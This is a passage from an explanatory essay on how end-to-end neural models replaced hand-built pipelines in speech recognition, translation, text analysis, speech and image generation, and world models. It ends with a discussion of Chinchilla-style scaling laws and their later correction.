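| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 145 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 |

Model size does not explain this order. IBM's newer model with about 1 billion parameters beats its older one with 8 billion, and both beat Voxtral with 24 billion. Most of the leading models with public designs use Conformer-type encoders, so convolution, which the Vision Transformer dropped, is still common in speech. Six of the top ten also produce their words with a large language model pretrained on text. This brings back the separate language model of older recognisers, but it now receives learned vectors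 instead of candidate phones, and developers can train it together with the encoder.

The ranking changes on recordings longer than 30 seconds. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, a closed commercial system, leads with an error rate of 7.32%, while Cohere's model, the best open one, has 9.73%. Srivastav and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest it may be tuning for particular kinds of speech.

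### Translation

Phrase-based translation, the standard approach of the 2000s, began with millions of sentences paired with their translations. One program worked out which words corresponded. Another collected short phrases and their likely translations in a table, so that "il fait froid" might come out as "it is cold". To translate a new sentence, the system cut it into phrases, looked them up, shuffled them and kept the candidate T with the highest score for the source sentence S:

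score(T) = Σ λₖ × hₖ(S, T)

People chose what each h measured: how common the phrase pair was, how fluent the result was according to the language model, how far the phrases had moved. Tuning set the weights λ. As in speech, the first neural networks served as one component of the existing system. In 2014, researchers at the company BBN added a network as one more h and improved Arabic-to-English translation by 3 BLEU points.

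In the same year, groups at Google and in Montreal trained single networks to read a whole sentence and produce its translation. These did away with the phrase table, but they needed a lot of text. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles measured how much in 2017, by training both designs on growing shares of an English–Spanish collection:

| English words in training | Phrase-based (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
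|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was close to useless with little data, but with plenty it beat even a phrase-based system that used a much larger language model and scored 30.4. Two years later, Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that careful tuning greatly reduces the amount of data a neural system needs to overtake a phrase-based one.

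Google switched its public service to neural translation in late 2016 and reported that this cut errors by 60% on average. The figure is easy to misread. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the "error" was the distance from the old system's score to that of human translators. From English to Chinese, the phrase-based system averaged 4.035, the neural one 4.594 and people 4.987, so the reduction was

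(4.594 − 4.035) / (4.987 − 4.035) ≈ 0.59

The raters saw isolated, fairly simple sentences. The improvement was real and large, but it did not mean 60% fewer wrong words.

Specialised neural translators then faced competition from general language models, which learn to translate largely as a by-product of training on text in many languages. WMT, the field's main conference, compares translation systems every year, and its organisers subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet" (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

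A year later people judged the best entries again. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, which won in 14 language pairs. Human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialist system from Tencent, came first in nearly every pair by automatic scoring but fell well below the leaders when people marked the errors. Some participants had trained their systems against one of the automatic scores, which tends to raise the score but may not improve the translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best in the constrained category, which limited the resources entrants could use.

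A general model can also be much weaker in some languages than in others. The top system averaged 94.5 out of 100 when translating into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, but only 11.5 into Maasai. Agreement among the Maasai annotators was fairly low, but that couldn't plausibly explain such a large gap.

WMT planned to have human judges evaluate nearly all entries in 2026 so that automatic scores could not eliminate any early. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports the company's own automatic comparison on the 2026 test texts. Tencent's translation model, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, scored 85.6. The best general model answering directly, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 86.9. General models that reason at length before answering scored higher, with 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 92.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Microsoft Translator, an older commercial service, scored 66.5.

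One of the two models used to produce these scores was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, and the other came from the Qwen family. With an OpenAI model as judge, the scores are closer together: DeepSeek 83.5, GPT-6.1 Sol 81.7, Tencent's specialist 81.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 79.2. Given what happened in 2025, small differences between automatic scores shouldn't be trusted much.

Specialist models are still more efficient. Tencent's translation model averaged 88.5 over four groups of tests, just ahead of the best general model that answers directly, at 88.0, and it needs less than a thirtieth of the computation of some models it beat. Between Mandarin and minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, it also beat every general model that answers directly, although GPT-6.1 Sol and several other reasoning models did better. Tencent's model is a language model tuned for translation, so its success doesn't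 support a return to phrase tables.

Hand-built pipelines are returning, now around the models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists entries in the 2026 conference programme that combine several language models and then check the result, and one that divides a document among a controller, executors and a reducer. It also lists a system for Northern Sami, a language with few translated texts, made of dictionaries and translation rules.

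### Text analysis

Before about 2018, a program that answered questions about a text usually analysed the text's grammar first. In the sentence "The plumber rang the nurse because her car was blocking his van", a tagger marked "car" as a noun and "blocking" as a verb. A parser then identified "car" as the subject of "blocking". Coreference resolution, which finds the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, linked "her" to the nurse. A final program could then answer the question "Whose car was in the way?"

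Each stage had its own hand-labelled examples and its own research community, and mistakes in one stage carried into the next. If four stages each handle 95% of sentences correctly, and their errors are independent, all four are right for only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of sentences.

Neural networks first replaced the pipeline's stages one at a time, and then some stages stopped using the output of earlier ones. In 2017 Kenton Lee and colleagues trained a coreference system without a parser, and it beat the best earlier system, which relied on one, by 1.5 points. A bigger change came in 2018 with BERT, a transformer from Google with up to 340 million parameters. Its main training task needed no labels. The team hid some of the words in a 3.3-billion-word text collection, and the network learned to fill them in from the words on both sides. To apply BERT to a task, researchers added one small output layer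 and briefly trained the whole network on that task's examples.

Predicting a missing word often requires grammar. After "the keys to the cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is", so a network that predicts well has to keep track of the subject. BERT received no parse trees, but its best version scored 93.2 on a standard test of questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 91.2 for people. GPT-3 and its successors don't need the extra output layer that BERT adds for each task, because a user can state the task in the prompt.

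The network may still carry out the old stages internally. In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammatical information from BERT's layers. Parts of speech were easiest to recover from early layers, sentence structure from later ones, and coreference from layers later still, which is roughly the order of the old pipeline. This is good evidence that the layers contain the information, but weaker evidence that BERT uses it in that order. The pipeline's designers had apparently identified useful information about sentences, but they may have been wrong to make every program compute it explicitly and commit to the answers.

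Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech, is remembered for joking that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes the joke but objects to the usual moral. Language models still depend on human knowledge, because people wrote the text. A chess program can generate endless games by itself, but no amount of computation can supply facts or rarer phrases missing from the text. Sutton himself said in 2025 that these models are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers's objection is a fair reply to the slogan that scale is all you need. But it doesn't change the history of the pipeline, because models now get that knowledge from raw text instead of tags and rules.

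### Cascades against direct speech models

In speech translation, pipelines still perform about as well as end-to-end models. A pipeline that transcribes speech and then translates the text loses intonation and carries recognition errors into the translation, but its two stages can learn from far more data than a direct model trained only on recordings paired with translations.

In WMT's 2025 translation task, the organisers supplied Whisper's transcripts for the speech portion, but entrants could use the original audio instead. Speech received lower scores than any other kind of source material, probably because of transcription errors. From English to Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 83.0 on news.

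Speech language models are meant to combine both advantages. They connect an audio encoder to a large language model through an adapter, a small trained part that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The language model can then draw on what it learned from text without needing an intermediate transcript. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers six speech language models, twelve cascades and four older direct models on 16 benchmarks, in 13 language pairs and nine conditions such as noise, accents and hesitant speech. All the models had fewer than about 32 billion parameters and ran with their makers' default settings, with one exception. The main score, a version of xCOMET, estimates translation quality without a reference translation and penalises output in the wrong language.

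The best results of each kind on ordinary speech were:

| Test | Cascade | Speech language model | Older direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 93.6 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| FLEURS, into English | 92.8 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST 2, from English | 88.9 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| CoVoST 2, into English | 85.4 | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| European Parliament, from English | 92.5 | 91.8 | 77.1 |
| WMT videos, from English | 66.2 | 66.3 | 26.6 |

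People reliably notice a difference of about two points on this scale, and the gap between the two leading designs is always smaller than that. The table slightly favors the cascades because it uses the best of twelve for each test. Qwen3-Omni, a single speech language model, beat the popular combination of Whisper and the language model Aya on all six tests. But only Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral kept up with the cascades, while the other four speech language models were mostly well behind. Qwen3-Omni also had weak spots, such as conversations that mix Mandarin and English, where it scored 70.3 against 78.8 for Whisper with Aya. Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades remain the most reliable choice overall.

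The value of text data is clearest when the same speech model is tested both alone and as the transcriber in a pipeline. OWSM, an open speech model, scored 51.7 when it translated from English by itself on FLEURS. When it only transcribed and Aya translated, the score was 91.8. Modularity also made it possible to reduce a gender gap without changing the speech recogniser. On a test of whether translations get people's gender right, Whisper with the language model Gemma 3 had a gap of 26.1% in favour of men. Replacing Gemma 3 with Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, changed this to a gap of 3.9% in favour of women.

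The strongest evidence for processing sound directly came from Mandarin dialects. When the test moved from standard Mandarin to regional dialects, the cascades' scores fell by 32% to 49%, while those of the five speech language models tested fell by 14% to 28%. However, the second stage of a cascade can learn to correct for some of the first stage's mistakes. Tencent, for example, trained its translation model to repair faulty text as it translates words that another program has read from an image.

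Results from IWSLT, the main competition for speech translation, agree with the findings of Papi and colleagues. They note that cascades consistently beat direct systems in the competition's 2024 and 2025 rounds, especially when the second stage was a strong language model. Teams still entered cascades in 2026, even for simultaneous translation, where the system must begin before the speaker has finished and running two models adds delay. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two such entries.

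These comparisons mostly score written words, which favours cascades because it ignores the intonation they lose. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether spoken translations convey what the speaker is trying to do. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale, which the paper attributes to current systems not prioritising this kind of fidelity. So direct models may have an advantage that the usual tests miss, but they have not yet achieved human-level results.

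Voice assistants face the same choice between a pipeline and a single model, but speed matters more. ChatGPT's first voice mode chained a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, and OpenAI gave its average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 as one network for text, images and sound, averaged 0.32 seconds and could respond to tone of voice. However, it reasoned less well from speech than from text. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it logic problems in late 2024, it solved 66% of them when they were spoken and 92% when they were written. A chain of separate models around GPT-4o did almost as well on the spoken problems as GPT-4o did on the written ones. By August 2025, OpenAI's next direct speech model solved 82.8% of the spoken problems. The gap had at least halved in under a year, but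 developers who valued accuracy over speed still had a reason to convert speech to text first.

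## How far has the change gone in generating images, video and speech?

Before neural networks, programs generated images and speech either by calculating them from hand-built models or by joining pieces cut from recordings.

Conventional computer graphics calculates. Artists describe a scene as thousands or millions of triangles, give each surface a material and place the lights. A renderer then works out how much light reaches the camera from every visible point:

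light leaving a point = light it emits + Σ over incoming directions of (incoming light × share reflected towards the camera × cosine of the angle of arrival)

This rule is much better founded than the hand-designed features of early image recognition, because it approximates real physics very well. The hard part is describing the scene. In 2001 Alexei Efros and William Freeman avoided that work with texture stitching, which covered surfaces with square blocks copied from a sample photograph. Their program chose blocks whose edges matched and cut each overlap along the line where the two blocks differed least. It could extend a lawn or a brick wall, but it couldn't generate an object such as a dog.

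### Speech synthesis

The best synthetic voices of the 2000s came from stitching too. Engineers recorded one speaker for many hours, cut the recordings into fragments, and searched for the sequence of fragments u with the lowest total cost:

Σ target cost(uᵢ) + Σ join cost(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

The target cost measures how badly a fragment fits the required sound and pitch, and the join cost measures how audible the seam is. The rival method predicted a few parameters, such as pitch and the shape of the spectrum, for every few milliseconds of speech. A vocoder, a hand-designed model of the voice, then turned these parameters into sound. This method needed less storage than joining fragments and made the tone easier to change, but the speech buzzed.

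DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) replaced the vocoder with a network that produced the sound wave one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio. Listeners gave it 4.21 out of 5 in US English, against 3.86 for Google's best system that joined recorded fragments of speech, 3.67 for a parametric system and 4.55 for real recordings. WaveNet still needed a separate program to analyse the text. In 2017 Google's Tacotron 2 replaced most of that analysis with a second network, which turned letters into a spectrogram that WaveNet then converted into sound. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, against 4.58 for real recordings.

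The next step was to train both networks as one, as VITS did in 2021. It scored 4.43, against 4.32 for the best two-stage system in the same test and 4.46 for recordings. VITS still relied on a program to convert spelling into phonemes. These tests used single sentences read aloud, where there was little room left to improve. They are weaker evidence about long or emotional speech.

### How diffusion makes a picture

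Most image and video generators now use diffusion. A network learns to remove noise from pictures, and then makes new pictures by removing noise from something that was only noise to begin with. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, give a compact version. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a real image x and random noise ε of the same size, pick a number t between 0 and 1, and mix them: z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε.
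2. Give the network z and t, usually with a label or caption, and have it predict the clean image.
3. Measure the error and adjust the parameters by back-propagation.

Generation starts at t = 0 with pure noise. The network predicts a clean image x̂, and the program moves z a small step in the direction

v = (x̂ − z) / (1 − t)

It then gets a new prediction and repeats, often about 50 times. For example, a pixel might have a true brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the network correctly predicts 0.8, the direction is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, and a step of 0.25 brings the pixel to 0.2, the same value as mixing the two at t = 0.5.

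The small steps matter because pure noise is compatible with any image, so the network's first prediction is a blurry average of many possible images. A small step settles the rough layout, which narrows the possibilities for the next prediction.

### Latent diffusion is a chain

Running a large network 50 times on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion, the dominant design, avoids this by working on a compressed version of the image. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them, shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers called a latent. Diffusion runs on the latents, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. For a 512 × 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder cuts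 the number of values 48-fold, from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 latent values.

A text-to-image system of this kind is a pipeline of three trained parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser, and the autoencoder. Developers usually train the autoencoder first and then freeze it, so the denoiser works with a code that nobody optimised for it. The autoencoder's compression also loses fine detail, which limits the quality of the final picture.

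Unlike in a speech-translation cascade, the training error in this chain could flow back from the denoiser to the autoencoder, because latents vary smoothly. Developers deliberately block it because the encoder could otherwise learn to produce latents that are easy to predict but useless for reconstructing images. If it turned every image into the same latent, the denoiser would predict that latent perfectly, but the decoder couldn't tell one image from another.

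### Training the parts together

Most of these experiments report the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers pass thousands of real and generated images through an older image classifier and compare the averages μ and covariances Σ of its internal features:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Lower is better. The figures below are for pictures of ImageNet's categories, at 256 × 256 pixels unless stated otherwise.

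The best-known joint method is REPA-E (2025). It adds an error term that pulls the denoiser's internal features towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. *GEAR* (2026) explains that REPA-E adjusts the autoencoder using this alignment error but not the diffusion error, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to oversimplify its output just to make denoising easier.

Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionBench*, measured the benefit by training the same denoiser design, with about 615 million parameters, for 80 passes over ImageNet on different latents:

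| Autoencoder | FID, original version | FID, after joint tuning with REPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 3.55 | 1.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.64 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.01 | 1.55 |

The gains were smaller when the same team trained models on captions. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions. Joint tuning raised the GenEval score from 0.611 to 0.691 with Qwen-Image's autoencoder, but left it at 0.64 with Stable Diffusion's. Across 21 latent models, FID on ImageNet correlated only weakly with the text-to-image scores (−0.38 to −0.58, where −1 would be perfect agreement).

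Several of these researchers also created REPA-E. Their comparison matches the training of the final denoiser but leaves out the computation used to tune the autoencoder and pretrain DINOv2. They expect the gap to narrow with longer training, since well-organised latents mainly speed up learning. They also froze each tuned autoencoder before training a new denoiser on it, so joint training here produced a better stage for a pipeline.

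*Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (Hsu, Wang and Schwing, 2026) went further and made one transformer encode, denoise and decode. With about 215 million parameters, it reached an FID of 2.08, compared with 3.96 for three separate networks of the same total size. A first version that only merged the networks was no better than UNITE, an earlier model that shares the encoder and denoiser but keeps a separate decoder, and it restored images much less faithfully. The improvement came from two design changes. Each position in the sequence now always stood for the same part of the image, and decoding got its own signal to distinguish it from denoising.

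The shared network uses all its parameters in every step, so models of equal size can need different amounts of compute. Hsu and colleagues controlled for training compute only in their comparison with UNITE, not in the one that showed a large gain over three separate networks. With 10% less compute than UNITE, their model was level with it, at 2.22 against 2.23, and with 20% more it improved to 2.15. They also stop the denoising error from reaching the encoder through the denoising target, to keep the latents from becoming trivial.

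Other methods prevent the collapse while still letting the generation error reach the encoder. *UNITE-AUDIO* (2026), which generates sound from captions, gives its encoder only part of a recording, while a slowly updated copy of the encoder receives all of it and supplies the target. Joint training does not always help, however. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) reports two attempts to train everything in a single stage. One never got below an FID of 2, and the other, which used the exact settings of the two-stage recipe, reached about 4.

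### Working directly on pixels

A more radical option is to remove the autoencoder. Early diffusion models worked on pixels, but they needed compute-heavy convolutional networks. Li and He used a plain transformer on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and found that its success depended on what it had to predict. With the same error measure, a model that predicted the clean image had an FID of 8.62, while one that predicted the noise had an FID of 372, too high for the images to be usable.

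They explain that natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values because neighbouring pixels are related. A network can discard most of the 768 numbers in a patch and still describe a plausible image patch. Noise has no such regularity, so a network that predicts noise has to preserve every number. When they used tiny images with only 48 numbers per patch, what the network predicted hardly mattered. The problem hadn't shown up in latent models because their patches were small too.

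The table shows results for 512 × 512 images. Computation is in billions of operations for one pass of the denoiser and excludes the autoencoder.

| Model | Works on | Computation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-G (2021) | pixels | 1,983 | 7.72 |
| DiT-XL/2 (2022) | latents | 525 | 3.04 |
| Li and He, second largest | pixels | 183 | 1.94 |
| Li and He, largest | pixels | 384 | 1.78 |
| RAE (2025) | latents built on DINOv2 | 642 | 1.13 |

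The pixel model beats the older latent model with about a third of the computation per pass. It loses to the newest latent model, which benefits from a vision model pretrained on a large image collection.

A much larger test favored latents over training on pixels from the start. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the design of Alibaba's 6-billion-parameter generator Z-Image and more than 20 billion image–text pairs, and changed only whether the model worked on latents or pixels. At equal compute, the latent model stayed ahead throughout. It had a head start because its autoencoder had already learned from many images.

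Jiang and colleagues got their best results by training on latents first and then switching the model to pixels. The resulting model scored 0.764 on GenEval, against 0.751 for the original Z-Image, though it was slightly worse at rendering long texts. It made a 1024 × 1024 picture in 4.56 seconds instead of 20.12. Most of the speedup came from larger patches, which pixel training tolerates better; removing the autoencoder alone made generation only 1.1 times as fast. The finished generator has no autoencoder, but people still designed the sequence of training stages that produced it.

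Some hand design also returned at the output stage. Li and He's model produces each patch separately, which leaves faint grid lines where patches meet. Jiang and colleagues smoothed these lines with a small, 10-million-parameter convolutional network. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) similarly adds a few convolutional blocks to sharpen the picture. Convolution's inductive bias is still worth building in at the output stage.

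Joint training has therefore usually done better than staged training at equal model size, and slightly better in one comparison at roughly equal compute. No experiment here shows a fully joint system beating the best staged one when the training compute for every pretrained part is counted.

### One network for text and images

The text encoder is the other component usually kept separate. Meta's Transfusion (2024) did without one by training a single transformer both to predict the next word in text and to remove noise from images. It used less than a third of the compute to beat Meta's earlier Chameleon design, which turned images into discrete tokens. But it kept a separate autoencoder and used a different measure of training error for text than for images.

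*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, drops the autoencoder and the separate text encoder. One transformer takes in words and raw pixel patches, and it can generate images, edit them, and place a given person or object in new scenes. The company built versions with 8 billion and over 200 billion parameters and reports that the smaller one equals or beats the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. But the smaller version began as Qwen3-VL, a model trained to understand images and text. A separate vision encoder still handles reference pictures, and a separate language model rewrites the user's prompt before generation. The comparison with Qwen-Image does not match data or compute, so it's unclear how much the single network contributed.

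### Does generation improve predictably with scale?

The first careful evidence came from the Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, which William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced in 2022. They trained 12 versions, combining four model sizes with three patch sizes, for the same number of steps. Smaller patches give the model more tokens to process, which raises computation without adding many parameters. FID (lower is better) fell from 153.6 for the version that used the least computation to 19.5 for the one that used the most, and its correlation with computation per pass was −0.93. A model with 33 million parameters and small patches matched one with 130 million parameters and larger patches, because both used about the same computation. Extra denoising steps could not make up for a smaller model.

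In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended this to text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, across a thousandfold range of compute. Error fell smoothly along a power law. For a fixed budget, the best balance was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio for language models. A model with 2 billion parameters would therefore need 400 billion image tokens, or about 390 million pictures at 1,024 tokens each. Training a smaller model on twice the ideal amount of data raised error by less than 0.5%, while using too little data made results much worse.

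The best balance between data and model size also depended on the measure of quality. As budgets grew, the best FID required data to grow faster than the model, while the best match between image and caption required the model to grow faster than the data. All the denoisers in the study used the same frozen autoencoder and text encoder, so the scaling law describes how one stage of a pipeline improves.

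Video models scale much like image models. In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.48–0.52 for images and 0.53–0.56 for video. With ten times the compute, the best image model is about 3.2 times as large and the best video model about 3.5 times. Their own design needed 7.3 times less compute than a standard video transformer to reach the same training error, so the position of a scaling curve depends on architecture.

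Forecasts from such curves can look more exact than they are. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) predicted an error of 0.6414 for a larger image model, and the actual value was 0.6340, a miss of about 1.2%. But in the fitted formula, 0.6183 of the predicted error is a floor that no amount of scale removes. The miss of 0.0074 is about a third of the remaining 0.0231.

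### Generated worlds and graphics engines

Interactive world models are the most direct challenge to conventional graphics. They generate video continuously and change it in response to the user, without a stored scene. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a model that produces 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and images into photorealistic worlds that users can explore and alter in real time.

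Game engines' clearest advantage is consistency over time. An engine stores the position of every object, so a door that a player leaves open is still open an hour later. A world model has to keep that fact in its internal record of earlier frames. *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the maximum length of a Genie session has doubled to about two minutes. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that longer sessions still show visible faults and that Gemini models work in the background to keep the world consistent. Genie 4 is therefore also a chain of models, with a reasoning model supervising a generator. Runway's sessions have no preset length, but that does not guarantee that the world stays consistent throughout.

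Research on ordinary video generators suggests that drift depends partly on a model's design. Chimera was trained on five-second clips but could generate 30-second videos, with FID only 6.5% worse in the last five seconds, compared with more than 50% worse for earlier models.

Physical accuracy is harder to judge. An engine's physics is simplified, but it applies the same equations every time. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding balls. With more data and larger models, the predictions became very accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range, but scaling barely helped outside it. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real experiments with solids, fluids and light, and had generators continue the videos. The best model scored about 30%, where 100% is the agreement between two real takes of the same event. How realistic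 the videos looked was nearly unrelated to how well they obeyed physics. Both tests show that realistic pictures are poor evidence of correct physics, but they predate the 2026 world models and don't measure today's systems.

Which tool gives better control depends on the job. In Runway's model, a user can type that the room floods or that a character draws a sword, and the generated world changes to match. In an engine, a programmer has to build the flood in advance, but it then happens the same way every time, which a game with fair rules or a robot simulator may need. Runway also lets users describe the physical rules of a world, although a description constrains the world less than an equation does.

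Still images give a rough guide to the cost per frame. The fastest version of Jiang and colleagues' pixel model makes a 1024 × 1024 picture in 0.20 seconds on a data-centre chip. At 24 frames per second, a two-minute session has 2,880 frames, which would take 576 seconds of chip time and cost 32 cents at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. To run in real time on one such chip, the model would have to be about five times faster. Video models can save work by reusing information between frames, so their cost may be quite different. By comparison, a games console commonly draws 60 larger frames per second on hardware the player already owns.

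The main expense of using an engine is having artists and programmers build the world beforehand, and a world model removes most of that expense. Google therefore presents Genie 4 as a tool for planning film scenes and trying out early game ideas, where a rough world in minutes is more useful than an exact one in months.

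## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Larger models trained on more data have usually beaten hand-designed pipelines so far. The forecast that this will continue rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or compute. Engineers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors, and extend it to predict the error of a larger model before anyone builds it.

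### The formula

The most widely used version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
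- E is the error floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. For text, it should equal the unpredictability of language itself. After "she put the cup on the", no model can be sure whether "table" or "shelf" comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. With α = 0.34, each doubling of the model removes about 21% of the size term.

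Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They knew N, D and L for each run and used them to estimate the five numbers E, A, B, α and β. A program started from a guess, predicted the loss of every run, and adjusted the five numbers to reduce the total mismatch between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. The mismatch grew with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs couldn't dominate the fit. Because the search could get stuck in a poor solution, the program repeated it from a grid of starting guesses and kept the best result.

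The formula also helps engineers divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a fixed C, a larger model must train on less data. Loss is lowest when model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

### Two recommendations and a correction

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that the loss of language models follows power laws, some across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as a network's depth or width mattered little within a wide range. They recommended training very large models on fairly little data, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 and several later models, with up to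 530 billion parameters, were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and training data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

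The two groups disagreed partly because of choices that distort results for small models. Most of Kaplan's models had few parameters, and their parameter count left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also followed the same schedule regardless of the run's length. This made short runs look worse than necessary, and so made extra data look less useful.

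Hoffmann's own fit turned out to be faulty too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

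The original search stopped too early because the program averaged the mismatches instead of adding them up, and the small average met its stopping condition. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods. The correction therefore left the practical advice unchanged, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice also held under various changes to the analysis.

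### What a fall of 0.07 means

The published numbers give these predictions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, or less than 4%. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14.4%, for the correct next token, and the larger model raises this to about 15.5%. This advantage multiplies from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text a probability about 1,350 times higher.

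A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. The formula predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 0.06, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The fall in loss does not show which abilities will improve. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words, so a fact that appears in one document or the decisive step of a proof hardly affects it. The formula also assumes that every token is new, although developers may have to repeat their data.

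The fit also doesn't reliably show how much improvement is left. With the corrected numbers, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. The original and corrected fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the original puts it 0.25 above the floor and the corrected one only 0.16. Using the original fit's unrounded numbers, including a β of 0.2849 instead of 0.28, changes Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.92, a difference about a fifth as large as the gain from ten times the compute.

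### Laws for images, and for images with text

Image recognition follows a similar law, with a floor. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that, for over two orders of magnitude of compute, the error of the best Vision Transformers fell along a power law. The curve flattened at both ends. The smallest models did better than a power law would predict, since even a program that always names the commonest category is sometimes right. The largest models did not tend towards zero error, so the fitted formula needs an added constant:

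error = a × C^(−b) + c

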